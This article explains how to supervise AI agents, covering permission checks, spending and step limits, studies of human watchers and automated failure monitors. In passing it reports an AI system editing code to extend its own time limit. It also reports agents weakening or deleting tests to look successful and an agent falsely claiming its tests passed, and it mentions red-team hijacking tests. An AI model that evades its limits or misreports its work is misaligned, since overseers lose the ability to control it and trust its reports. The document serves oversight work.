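Anthropic did commission tests from outside firms. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions and never succeeded. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real runs, and auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic made improvements and 7% afterwards. Both firms tested deliberate attacks, so their results are weak evidence about agents that misunderstand their users. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison with human testers. Yan cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

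Many people now use auto mode without having chosen it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs started in manual mode.

### Permitted actions that achieve nothing

The 89% figure covers dangerous commands, not wasted work. A reviewer can often recognise a dangerous action from the command and the user's request. If a manager asks for a report and the agent tries to delete a backup on another drive, the action is suspect whatever came before it. Recognising wasted work takes more context, because each action may be permissible on its own. The reviewer has to know what the person wanted and what the agent has found so far, then judge whether the last twenty steps brought the goal closer.

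Suppose the manager had kept her original eight-word request and switched on auto mode, and the agent had adopted its email rule again. If the agent edited the table directly, the second model wouldn't check the edit, because the table is inside the project folder. If the agent used a command, the second model would see that she had asked to remove duplicates and that the command did so, but it couldn't see the rows. Auto mode, working as Anthropic designed it, would therefore let the agent merge the two restaurants.

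Permission checks also miss wasted computing. Claude Code always permits reading, so an agent can open the same file forty times without needing approval. Auto mode may even make such runs longer, because fewer approval prompts bring someone back to the screen. Most of the reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in concerned direction and scope rather than dangerous commands. Anyone who hands approvals to a second model therefore still needs a way to check progress, such as a checkpoint, a limit, or a monitor that tries to predict failure from the record of a run.

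### Five questions

People seem to choose how closely to supervise agents more by habit than by task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. A fixed set of questions, like the procedure below, can help fit supervision to the task. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, but each part follows from the evidence above.

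1. Can the person undo everything the agent is able to do? If not, she should remove whatever access it doesn't need. Any irreversible action that remains should have its own approval prompt, which shows the amount, the recipient or the files concerned. She should keep such prompts rare enough to read each one properly.
2. How much damage could the other actions do before anyone noticed? If the answer is very little, a second model or an isolated copy is protection enough. For a live database or a payment system, someone who understands the commands should approve them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
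3. What would a wasted run cost in computing and lost time? If it would cost a dollar and ten minutes, she can let it finish. If it would cost a night, she should approve a plan and set a checkpoint as soon as there is something to look at.
4. How easily can she check the result? With a reliable test, she can leave the checking until the end. If checking the finished work would take as long as doing it, she needs to see intermediate results that she can judge quickly.
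5. How has this agent done on similar tasks? Without a record, she should supervise more closely than the other answers suggest.

Reversibility and damage determine which actions need a person's permission. The other answers determine how often someone should look at the work in between.

A short record of success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent succeeds at a task n times in a row, the highest failure rate p compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives a p of 26% after ten successes and almost 10% after thirty. The calculation assumes that the tasks are alike, that the outcomes are independent and that someone checked each result. The count has to restart when the model or the kind of task changes.

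### The questions applied to three tasks

Suppose the firm has two tasks besides the customer list. The manager wants to email all 6,000 customers about new delivery terms, and a programmer wants an agent to adapt the firm's web shop overnight to the new version of a library, a package of ready-made code that the shop uses.

| | Merging customers | Updating the library | Emailing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
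| Can someone undo it? | Yes, the agent works on a copy | Yes, the agent works on a copy without access to the live shop | Not once the emails have gone out |
| Possible damage | A wrong report, if she passes it on | Little until the programmer accepts the changes | Wrong terms or private details reach customers |
| Cost of a wasted run | A few dollars | A night, and perhaps much more computing | Very little |
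| Checking the result | Hard from the totals, easy from the list of pairs | Mostly automatic, with tests | Easy for the text, harder for the list of recipients |
| The agent's record | None | Twenty successful updates | Good drafts, but no mailings |

For the customer list, the manager should approve the plan and the pairs of customers to be merged, then let the agent continue. Approving each command would add little, since she can't read most of them and the agent has access only to a copy of the list. She should also look up a few merged customers afterwards, because the agent has no track record yet. If the next few months go well, she could check only the pairs with clearly different names.

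The library update suits an unattended run. After twenty successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, but a failure would not harm the live shop, so the main risk is a wasted night. The programmer can start the run before he leaves, look at the first part of the shop the agent converts, and check whether its tests pass. If they do, he sets a spending limit and goes home, then reviews the changes in the morning before accepting any.

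The mailing uses the least computing of the three runs, but one of its actions, sending the emails, needs the strictest control. The agent can draft the text and assemble the list of recipients without supervision as long as it cannot send anything. The manager then reads the draft, sends herself a test email and checks how the agent chose the recipients. She then approves a first batch of 50 customers. If one of them replies that the delivery dates are wrong, she has to send 50 corrections instead of 6,000.

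## Setting limits and watching the run

The programmer who leaves the library update running overnight needs a way to end the run while he sleeps. He can set a limit on steps, tokens, money or time, and the software around the agent will end or pause the run when it reaches that limit. Limits are dependable but crude because they ignore the quality of the work. A person watching the run can judge the work, but experiments suggest that people often miss errors that happen in front of them.

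### What a limit should count

Microsoft built TokenOps to control the cost of individual runs. According to its account of the system, each call to the model costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. The number of calls is roughly the number of sequential steps multiplied by the number of sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of the task. A run can therefore become expensive through many tokens per call, many steps or many sub-agents.

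A step limit stops an endless loop but is a poor guide to token use, because one step may use 10,000 tokens and another 200,000. The limit may also not count steps taken by sub-agents. If the main agent can take 30 steps and start ten sub-agents with 30 steps each, the run can make 330 calls to the model. Capping how many sub-agents work at once slows token use but doesn't limit the total.

A token limit tracks cost more closely, provided it counts the text that the model rereads from the cache. In the repair study, Claude Code's failed runs used fewer uncached input tokens than its successful ones, so a limit on uncached input would have tended to stop the successful runs. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page on limits in the Docker Agent tool, describes a count that includes cached text. The tool also offers a money limit, but if it doesn't know a model's price, it warns the user and leaves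 that model's use out of the total.

Time limits help stop a frozen agent, which may use no tokens and so never reach a token limit. Docker Agent counts only the time that agents spend working, so the limit doesn't expire while they wait for a person. A programmer who needs the result by a certain hour would have to track that deadline separately.

### Why a monthly budget comes too late

According to Microsoft, the usual control on spending is a monthly cap for an account or a team. Some gateways, programs that pass requests on to a model, can enforce such a cap by refusing requests once the account has used up its budget. Microsoft lists several of these gateways in its own comparison, so it overstates the case when it argues that a cap can't stop a runaway run because the total is known only after the run has finished.

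A more serious problem is that a monthly cap large enough for everybody's work is far too large for one run. If a team with a $5,000 cap has spent $200 when an agent starts looping, the agent can spend the remaining $4,800 before the cap takes effect. The cap then blocks everyone else's runs too. Alerts don't solve this unless somebody acts on them. Pike's start-up kept getting emails about its usage and still spent $10,000 in a week.

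To limit the cost of a single run, software has to label every call in the run and check the total before allowing the next one. This is harder with several agents. In an early test of TokenOps, one agent did research and another summarised the findings, with a budget of $2 for the whole run. Each agent kept its own count, so together they could have spent $4 without failing a check. Microsoft fixed the fault by giving them one shared count. The system also calculates the maximum possible cost of each call before making it. If that exceeds the remaining budget, the system shortens the permitted output or stops the run.

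Microsoft reports that in its own 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within budget from 18 to 26. The comparison was with runs that had no controls, which are easy to improve on. Microsoft doesn't report how many answers were right, and concedes that a cost limit can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

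### A limit the agent can't change

The AI Scientist, which tried to extend its own time limit, is a 2024 system that Sakana AI built to carry out every step of a research project, including writing and editing the code for its own experiments. Passi and Singh say that it reached a final result by bypassing the limit, but the account they quote describes only an attempt.

If an agent's job is to get an experiment to finish, a timeout message looks like any other error, and the agent deals with errors by editing code. The case can be explained without any wish to escape control. It is a single case from an old system, The AI Scientist, but the same thing could happen wherever an agent can edit its own limit.

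A limit should therefore run in a separate program, with settings that the agent has no permission to change. The agent may not follow an instruction such as "use at most 50 steps". Microsoft enforces limits without language models, using fixed rules that compare a count with a ceiling. Docker Agent reads its limits from a settings file, which should be stored outside any folder the agent can edit. Its limits also don't cover agents that run in an external harness. For these reasons, a low cap set with the model's provider is a worthwhile backstop.

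### What current tools offer

Docker Agent, like Anthropic's developer toolkit, has no limits by default. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its toolkit, describes a limit on steps. In July, GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) announced a spending limit for the command-line version of Copilot, its programming agent. GitHub says that a stuck session in the separate version of Copilot that runs on its servers times out after an hour.

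| Tool | What the user can limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's toolkit | Steps that use a tool; money, including sub-agents | No limit | The run ends with an error label and no closing text |
| OpenAI's toolkit | Steps | The guide gives no number | The run ends with an error, unless the developer has prepared a closing message |
| Docker Agent | Money, tokens and working time, shared by all agents in a session | No limit | The run ends with a message that names the limit |
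| Copilot, command line | AI credits, GitHub's measure of usage, including sub-agents | The user sets the limit | The agent wraps up and reports, or asks the user for more |

Usage counts and limits can work differently from what developers expect. In Anthropic's toolkit, the basic usage figure covers only the main agent, and a different field gives the total including sub-agents. Docker Agent checks its limits between steps, so a run can exceed a limit while finishing its current step. For example, a 15-minute limit won't interrupt a command that hangs for three hours. Docker Agent's counts also reset to zero when its server restarts, even if the agent resumes an old conversation.

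### Where to set the limit

Suppose an agent runs 100 times on similar tasks. Seventy runs succeed, and the other 30 fail after using 5 million tokens each. The median successful run uses 1 million tokens, 95% of successful runs use no more than 2 million, and the longest uses just under 4 million.

A limit of 2 million tokens saves 3 million on each failed run, or 90 million in all. It also cuts off 5% of the 70 successful runs, which is three or four. The same calculation for other limits gives the following results.

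| Limit | Tokens saved on failed runs | Successful runs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 30 million | None |
| 2 million | 90 million | 3 or 4 |
| 1 million | 120 million | 35 |

Lowering the limit from 4 million to 2 million tokens saves 60 million tokens but loses three or four successful runs. Lowering it again to 1 million saves only another 30 million tokens and loses more than 30 further successful runs. A limit's catch rate is the share of failing runs it stops, and its false stop rate is the share of otherwise successful runs it stops. The 2-million-token limit has a catch rate of 100% and a false stop rate of 5%.

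Whether the limit is worth setting depends on token prices. With the context growth and cached prices from the earlier example, the 90 million tokens cost about $32, so the limit saves roughly $9 for every success it cuts off. Without caching, it saves $270, or $77 for every lost success. If a finished library update saves the programmer an hour, it is worth more than $9 to him, so at the cached prices, ending the long runs outright would cost him more than it saved.

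The example also overstates the benefit of the limit, because its failed runs use five times as many tokens as a typical success, while the studies of coding agents suggest a factor closer to two. If each failed run used only 2 million tokens, the same limit would save nothing. Limits are mainly useful for the rare run that uses many times the usual amount. If the limit stops one run that would have reached 100 million tokens, it saves 98 million, more than it saves on the 30 ordinary failures combined.

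Setting a limit this way requires a record of successful runs. The programmer has only 20 successful updates, so his 95th percentile depends on the one or two longest, and a limit somewhat above the longest would be better. He should start a new record if he changes the model or the harness, because the harness can affect token use far more than failure does. The manager has no record for her customer list, so she can start with the amount she is prepared to lose, perhaps $10, and adjust it after a few runs.

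### When a run reaches the limit

Ending the run at once gives the firmest control over spending, but it can lose work. Anthropic's toolkit lets the developer resume the session with a higher limit and its full context. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports being unable to retrieve the last results after a step limit ended a run, although the agent seemed to have done part of the work. This is only one person's report, but it is a reason to have agents save intermediate results in files. A sudden end can also leave a job half done. If the manager's agent stopped after deleting rows but before moving their orders, the table would be worse than before, though only a copy would be damaged.

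A softer approach is to have the agent wrap up. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer from what it has. Microsoft tried this on a research agent whose search results had missing text and masked prices. Those results don't give the agent the prices, so an instruction to answer anyway may encourage it to guess. It would be safer to ask it to report what is finished, what is missing and what is holding up the work.

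The agent can also ask the user to raise the limit and then continue from where it stopped, as Copilot does in interactive sessions. This could rescue the three or four good runs in the example. But 30 of the 33 or 34 requests would come from failing runs, so a user who agreed out of habit would lose almost all the savings. Docker makes its budget stops final for a related reason. It treats a budget as a deliberate ceiling, which the user can raise only by editing the settings.

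When somebody is available, the agent should pause at the limit and report, so that person can raise the limit by a fixed amount if the report shows progress. Reviewing 34 paused runs at two minutes each takes more than an hour, which is worth more than $32 to most employers. However, 30 of those runs were failing, and somebody would have had to find that out eventually. For an overnight run, the programmer can let the run stop at the limit, save the session and decide in the morning whether to resume it.

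### How well people watch

A token limit takes effect only after the agent has used the tokens, while a person watching might notice a mistake much earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a browser agent whose users can read a log, watch the live browser, edit the plan and take over. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result.

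The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

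Reading the log wasn't always enough either. One participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Following three tasks at once makes errors easier to miss, but eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

Two further studies, each with 12 people, used finished runs, so nobody had to keep up with a working agent. In the first, participants judged the agent's answers using three different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent on average five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People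 who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

The last study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the agent's steps. The researchers asked participants to judge each answer within about five minutes. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, a difference that could be chance in such a small study. When they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Even with a finished run and about four minutes per answer, people missed almost half the errors.

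In another experiment, people watched one agent at a time. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages, each with one manipulative design, such as an already ticked box for agreeing to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

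Across the 16 pages, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when watching. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 pages, but its results show improvement on only ten, no change on four, and a decline on two.

That comparison is also a weak measure of what the watching added, because Operator did well by itself. In an earlier part of the study, it avoided the manipulation on 11 pages and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five pages, watchers avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, with a range of 25% to 82%. Some of their success came from ending a task as soon as something looked odd, which protects the user but leaves the work undone.

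Watching also took effort and narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed what was happening elsewhere on the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. These are participants' own accounts, and the researchers didn't measure effort directly. A live agent might be harder to follow than a recording with a pause button. The experiment tested deception by web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people notice wasted work.

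### A few signs instead of a log

Passi and Singh argue that builders often display whatever the system can easily supply rather than what a person needs to notice. A scrolling log may show that the agent opened a web page, but it won't make clear that the agent kept a wrong figure from it. The person has to find the important line among hundreds while new ones keep arriving. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act.

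In the biology laboratory, for example, the lead researcher could see on the leg-movement plot whether the positions of the two legs looked right before the labelling began. The agent had to label each moment as "stance", when a fly's leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. This meant turning the leg's position in each video frame into a speed, smoothing out the noise and applying a cutoff. A second plot showed the speed, with the cutoff as a dotted line. It also shaded the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels mean nothing while it is grooming. A trained classifier could also have separated the two states, but the researcher could see the cutoff on the screen.

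The plots work because their expected shape comes from knowledge of how flies walk, not from the agent's description of its own work. They still miss labels that have shifted by one frame. Catching those would take another check, such as comparing a few labels with the video. The laboratory examines its test runs after they finish rather than watching them continuously, so nobody there has measured how well the plots would work during a run.

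Instead of reading the log, the manager could follow three numbers: the size of the customer table, the number of orders without a customer, and total sales. The table should shrink by exactly the number of pairs she approved, and her instructions already tell the agent to check the other two. A short script that the agent can't edit should calculate all three, because if the agent reports them itself, she is still relying on its account.

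In almost any task, an unusually long run is worth checking. The threshold for checking can be lower than the limit for stopping a run, because a check doesn't end a good run. In the example with 100 runs, checking every run that reaches 1 million tokens means 65 checks, 30 of which find a failing run. Waiting until 2 million tokens reduces this to 33 or 34 checks and finds the same 30 failing runs, but by then those runs have used another 30 million tokens.

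Software can easily detect repeated actions. When the same action keeps producing the same result, TokenOps sends the agent a correction, then stops the run if the repetition continues. However, a repeated command can be harmless, such as when an agent is waiting for a long test to finish. Newer models also tend to get stuck in more varied ways, so a run may be stuck even if no action repeats.

A change outside the stated scope is reason to check the run immediately, even if it has just started. Software can detect such changes by comparing the changed files with the folders named in the instruction, so nobody has to watch for them.

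In programming, the number of passing tests is a rough measure of progress. It may fall for a while during a large change, but if it hasn't risen for an hour or two, the agent may be stuck. An agent can also make its progress look better by weakening or deleting tests, so any unexpected change to the test files is a warning sign.

These thresholds are rules of thumb, and programs that learn to predict failure from past runs may eventually do better. The response to a crossed threshold also has to fit the situation. The programmer won't see a message while he is asleep, so for the library update he can have the software pause the run if the agent changes a file outside the shop's folder or goes two hours without a newly passing test. If the alarm is false, the agent does no more work that night, but he can resume the session in the morning.

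## Stopping a failing run and starting again

In the morning, the programmer finds that the software paused his library update at step 60, after two hours without a newly passing test. He can let the agent continue, send it a correction, do the work himself, or start a fresh run. The tokens the agent has already used shouldn't affect his choice, because no option will recover them. He has to compare how much more time and computing each option will take with its chance of success.

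Continuing costs more than it seems, because the context is already long. At the cached prices in the earlier example, steps 61 to 80 would cost $1.04, while a fresh run of 40 steps would cost $0.89. The cache will also have expired overnight, which adds roughly 40 cents to the price of resuming. If both runs had the same chance of success, he should start again. But he can't easily tell from a log how likely the old run is to succeed. Researchers have tried to predict success partway through a run by asking the agent or by having a monitor read its steps.

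Any rule for stopping runs, such as a limit, has a catch rate for failing runs and a false stop rate for good ones. Research papers use other names for these rates, and they use "recall" in two different ways. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses "recall" for the catch rate and "false-positive rate" for the false stop rate. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recall" for the share of successful runs that a monitor allows to finish. A recall of 90% in that paper is a false stop rate of 10%, and it doesn't measure how many failing runs the monitor catches. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "failure capture" and "false-kill rate", which are harder to misread.

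### Whether agents know they are failing

An agent that recognised its own failure could report it and stop. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task: solving programming problems from SWE-bench, answering questions that can take several searches, playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and managing the stock of a simulated electronics distributor.

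The researchers recorded each agent working through a task, then replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model saw only the run so far and how much of its budget it had used. It had to estimate how much more it would need, as a range, or answer that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run was already over, the researchers could compare each answer with what had happened.

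When the models' estimates were wrong, they were more often too low than too high. The paper's main text reports this for all twenty pairings of model and task, but one chart's caption reports it only for most. The models were also slow to predict failure. After using 60% of the budget on a run that would fail, they still rated it feasible more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

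A model's skill at a task was only weakly correlated with its ability to judge its own progress (about 0.35). Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate on the programming problems but recognised just 7 of its 18 failing runs before they ended, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 12 of 20. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the five models, recognised 5 of 40.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the first answer of "impossible" had ended each run. This rule would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failing runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. From their counts, it would have stopped between 37% and 58% of failing runs. They also report a "false-abort rate" of 2.2 to 6.6%, but this counts single answers rather than runs. The model is asked the question at every turn, so a good run is more likely to be stopped than that rate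 suggests. Since the models succeeded in roughly 32 to 62% of their runs, the drop in success rate means the rule would have stopped somewhere between 3% and 13% of the runs that otherwise succeeded.

The savings varied widely by task. They were highest for the simulated distributor, at 42 to 91%, but the researchers had set unreachable targets for half of those runs, and some of these may have looked hopeless early on. On the search questions, the rule saved almost nothing for four of the five models because the runs were too short. On the programming problems, it saved 7 to 51% and stopped no good runs. This last result is encouraging, but it rests on 64 runs per model and a sample of the steps in them.

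These savings also leave out the computing needed to ask the question. An agent that answers it at every step reads its context about twice as often, so in practice someone would ask every ten steps or so and catch some failures later.

Training can improve a model's judgement on a narrow task. A small model correctly classified only 25.5% of Sokoban positions as feasible or impossible before training, and about 90% after practising on examples. The improvement mostly didn't carry over to other tasks.

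### Monitors that read the agent's steps

An outside monitor doesn't rely on the agent's assessment of its own work. Wang and colleagues built one called FailFast from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The freely available models it monitored have 9 to 31 billion parameters, so running FailFast adds less than 1% to the computing.

At each step, FailFast reads the problem description, the last eight steps, and the most recent step that changed the code. It estimates how likely the run is to fail and how many of the tests that the repair should fix would now pass. A formula combines these two estimates and the number of steps so far into a risk score. FailFast ignores the scores from the first 20 steps, which are noisy, then stops the run once enough later steps have scored above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold that catches the most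 failing runs for a given false stop rate, such as 5%.

The researchers trained FailFast on 350 problems from SWE-bench Verified, each of which an agent had attempted 11 times. They labelled every part of a run with the run's final result. They also repeated the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the project and ran the tests on the agent's intermediate edits, so that the monitor could also learn from partial progress. FailFast needs only the visible text of a run, so the researchers could train it on runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and use it on three others, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

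Failing runs tend to be longer, so a monitor is only worth having if it beats a well-chosen step limit. Wang and colleagues tested this with a control that uses only the number of steps. Both methods had a target false stop rate of 5%.

| Agent's model | Catch rate, FailFast | Catch rate, run length alone | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, run length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
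| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

FailFast saved 4 to 9 percentage points more than the step count did. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two methods caught the same share of failing runs, but FailFast stopped them sooner. A larger, 4-billion-parameter version of the monitor was no better overall.

The savings include tokens from good runs that the monitor stopped by mistake. On Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stopped 67 of 500 runs, and about 16 of those would have succeeded. Counting these lost successes, the tokens used per solved problem fell by about 16% rather than 20.4%. At a target of 25%, FailFast caught 68% of failing runs and saved 49% of all tokens, but it also stopped about a quarter of the good runs. Few people would accept losing that many good runs unless the stopped tasks got a second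 attempt.

Ruan and colleagues looked for earlier warnings in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In each of the first six rounds, a simple statistical formula converts these numbers into a risk score, and the run stops if the score exceeds that round's threshold. The thresholds have to be set together because the risk of stopping a good run accumulates across rounds. Two checks that each stop 2% of good runs will together stop between 2% and 4%, depending on how many runs they both stop. The method therefore searches for the combination of thresholds that saves the most computing while keeping the total share of good runs stopped within the target.

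The method saved 25 to 60% of generated tokens at a target false stop rate of 10%, and 14 to 45% at a target of 5%. In one case at the 5% target, a monitor using activations saved 42%, while one limited to visible behaviour saved 10%. However, Ruan and colleagues tested only small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. They also measured savings only in the text that the models wrote, whereas most of an agent's bill comes from the text it reads.

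Most customers couldn't use this method anyway, because it requires access to the model's internal computations. Wang and colleagues note that most commercial services don't even reveal the probabilities a model assigns to tokens.

Ruan and colleagues also calculated how much evidence is needed to show that a monitor is safe. Even if the monitor stops no successful runs in a test, the test must include about 149 of them to give 95% confidence that the false stop rate is at most 2%, and 299 for at most 1%. The calculation is the same as for an agent's record of success, so the programmer's 20 successful updates could show only that the false stop rate is at most 14%.

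### Whether the savings cover the cost

Liang and colleagues tested how well a monitor works on tasks it has not been adjusted for. Their monitor, StopLoss, averages the risk scores of five versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. It checks a run every three steps, starting at step 5, and reads only the step number and the last three steps. The researchers trained it on the outcomes of nearly 5,000 programming tasks. Using a separate set of successful runs, they set its thresholds so that it would stop at most 5% of them, then left the thresholds unchanged. The test tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a related collection whose tasks cost more to run.

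| Tasks and agent's model | Catch rate | False stop rate | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

The same 5% target produced false stop rates between 0% and 27.8%. In the worst case, StopLoss cut total spending by about 45% but lost 40 of 144 solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs are part of the reason, because a good run then has to pass more checks. A company with thousands of interchangeable tasks might accept the loss, since each solution became cheaper, but the programmer needs one particular update, so the savings would not be worth the risk of losing it.

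FailFast stayed close to its target, but Wang and colleagues chose its thresholds using its scores on the test problems. They report nearly identical results when they chose the thresholds on separate problems, though these came from the same collection. Before using a monitor on a new kind of work, operators should measure its false stop rate there by letting it raise alarms without stopping any runs.

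Liang and colleagues also derive a condition for early stopping to pay. Let g be the share of the agent's spending that the stops avoid, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same spending, and r the false stop rate. The cost per solved task then changes by the factor

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This is below 1 only if g is greater than m + r, so the savings have to exceed the monitoring and the lost successes combined.

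Large models often cost more than they save when they act as monitors, though they can be worth the price on expensive runs. Liang and colleagues gave several of them the same excerpts and asked how likely the run was to fail. Claude Opus 5 ranked the runs by risk better than any other monitor in the study. On SWE-bench Verified, its stops avoided 16% of the agent's spending, but its checks cost 45% of that spending, and the cost per solved task rose by 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20 for a set of runs that cost $28.44. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent on SWE-bench Pro, where there was more to save, Opus 5 caught 31% of failing runs, stopped 5% of good ones and lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%.

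All these figures are based on full price for every token the agent reads. At cached-token prices, the runs would cost less, so stopping them would save less, but the small excerpts that a monitor reads would cost about the same.

Two runs from the study show how a monitor can misjudge risk. In one, the agent struggled for several steps to recover a stuck terminal. StopLoss gave it a very high risk score and stopped it, but the agent would have recovered and solved the problem. In the other, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. Its risk score stayed moderate, but its work failed the final tests.

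### A bad run or a hard task

A monitor can perform well in such tests without detecting anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming problems that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first problem nine times and the second once. A monitor could perform well on these attempts while ignoring the agent's steps, by assigning a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first problem and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second.

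Researchers usually score such a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten failing and ten successful runs here make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failing run is at the hard problem and the successful run is at the easy one, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both runs are at the same problem, and these ties add 9. The monitor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90, although it doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at either problem.

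Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for this effect in large collections of repeated attempts. More than 99.9% of the pairs of attempts used to calculate the usual scores compared different tasks or different models. In 80,000 runs by older Llama models, a monitor that read the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 when comparing attempts by the same model at the same task. The same-model, same-task AUROC rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. In 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at about 0.5, which is chance level, even after 20 turns. Published monitors and monitors that read activations were also weak early in a run.

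The problem also occurs outside programming. In tau2-bench, which tests tool use in areas such as retail and telecommunications, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate would reach an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98.

The researchers then simulated agents that had a fixed number of tokens for many tasks. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Allocating tokens by estimated task difficulty worked better than stopping runs.

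Stopping a hopeless run saves tokens whether the run is bad or the task is too hard, so the simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, which didn't test FailFast or StopLoss, doesn't refute the savings that those monitors achieved. Wang and colleagues also trained FailFast partly on pairs of successful and failing runs of the same problem, so that it would have to learn to recognize more than how hard a problem is.

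Their own results suggest that task difficulty still accounts for much of what the monitor catches. When they withheld the recent steps, leaving the monitor with little besides the problem description and the step count, its catch rate at the 5% target fell only from 30.5% to 22.8%. Whether the same is true of StopLoss is an open question, because the researchers ran each model only once on each test task.

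Whether to retry a stopped run depends on why it failed. If the run went off course by chance, a fresh attempt may well succeed. If the task is too hard for the agent, a fresh attempt will probably fail too, and the programmer would do better to divide the task or use a stronger model.

### When most runs succeed

An alarm is also less likely to be correct when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor has a catch rate of 50% and a false stop rate of 5%, which is better than FailFast achieved. The table shows what it would do in 1,000 runs.

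| | 65% of runs succeed | 95% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 350 | 50 |
| Failing runs that it stops | 175 | 25 |
| Good runs that it stops | 32 or 33 | 47 or 48 |
| Share of stops that are right | 84% | 34% |

In both columns, the monitor stops half of the failing runs and 5% of the good ones. The second column has so many good runs that the monitor stops more good runs than failing ones. This happens whenever more than about 91% of runs succeed.

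Liang and colleagues' condition can be used to estimate how stopping runs affects cost, assuming that a failing run uses twice as many tokens as a successful one, that every stop comes halfway through a run, and that monitoring is free. When 65% of runs succeed, stopping avoids 14% of the spending and loses 5% of the successes, so the cost per solved task falls. When 95% succeed, stopping still loses 5% of the successes but avoids only 4.6% of the spending, so the cost per solved task rises slightly, even without counting the programmer's time.

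As agents improve, automatic stopping therefore becomes harder to justify on the tasks they do well. The programmer's record of 20 successes suggests his updates are closer to the second column, so an alarm should pause the run and prompt him to check it.

### Redirecting and restarting

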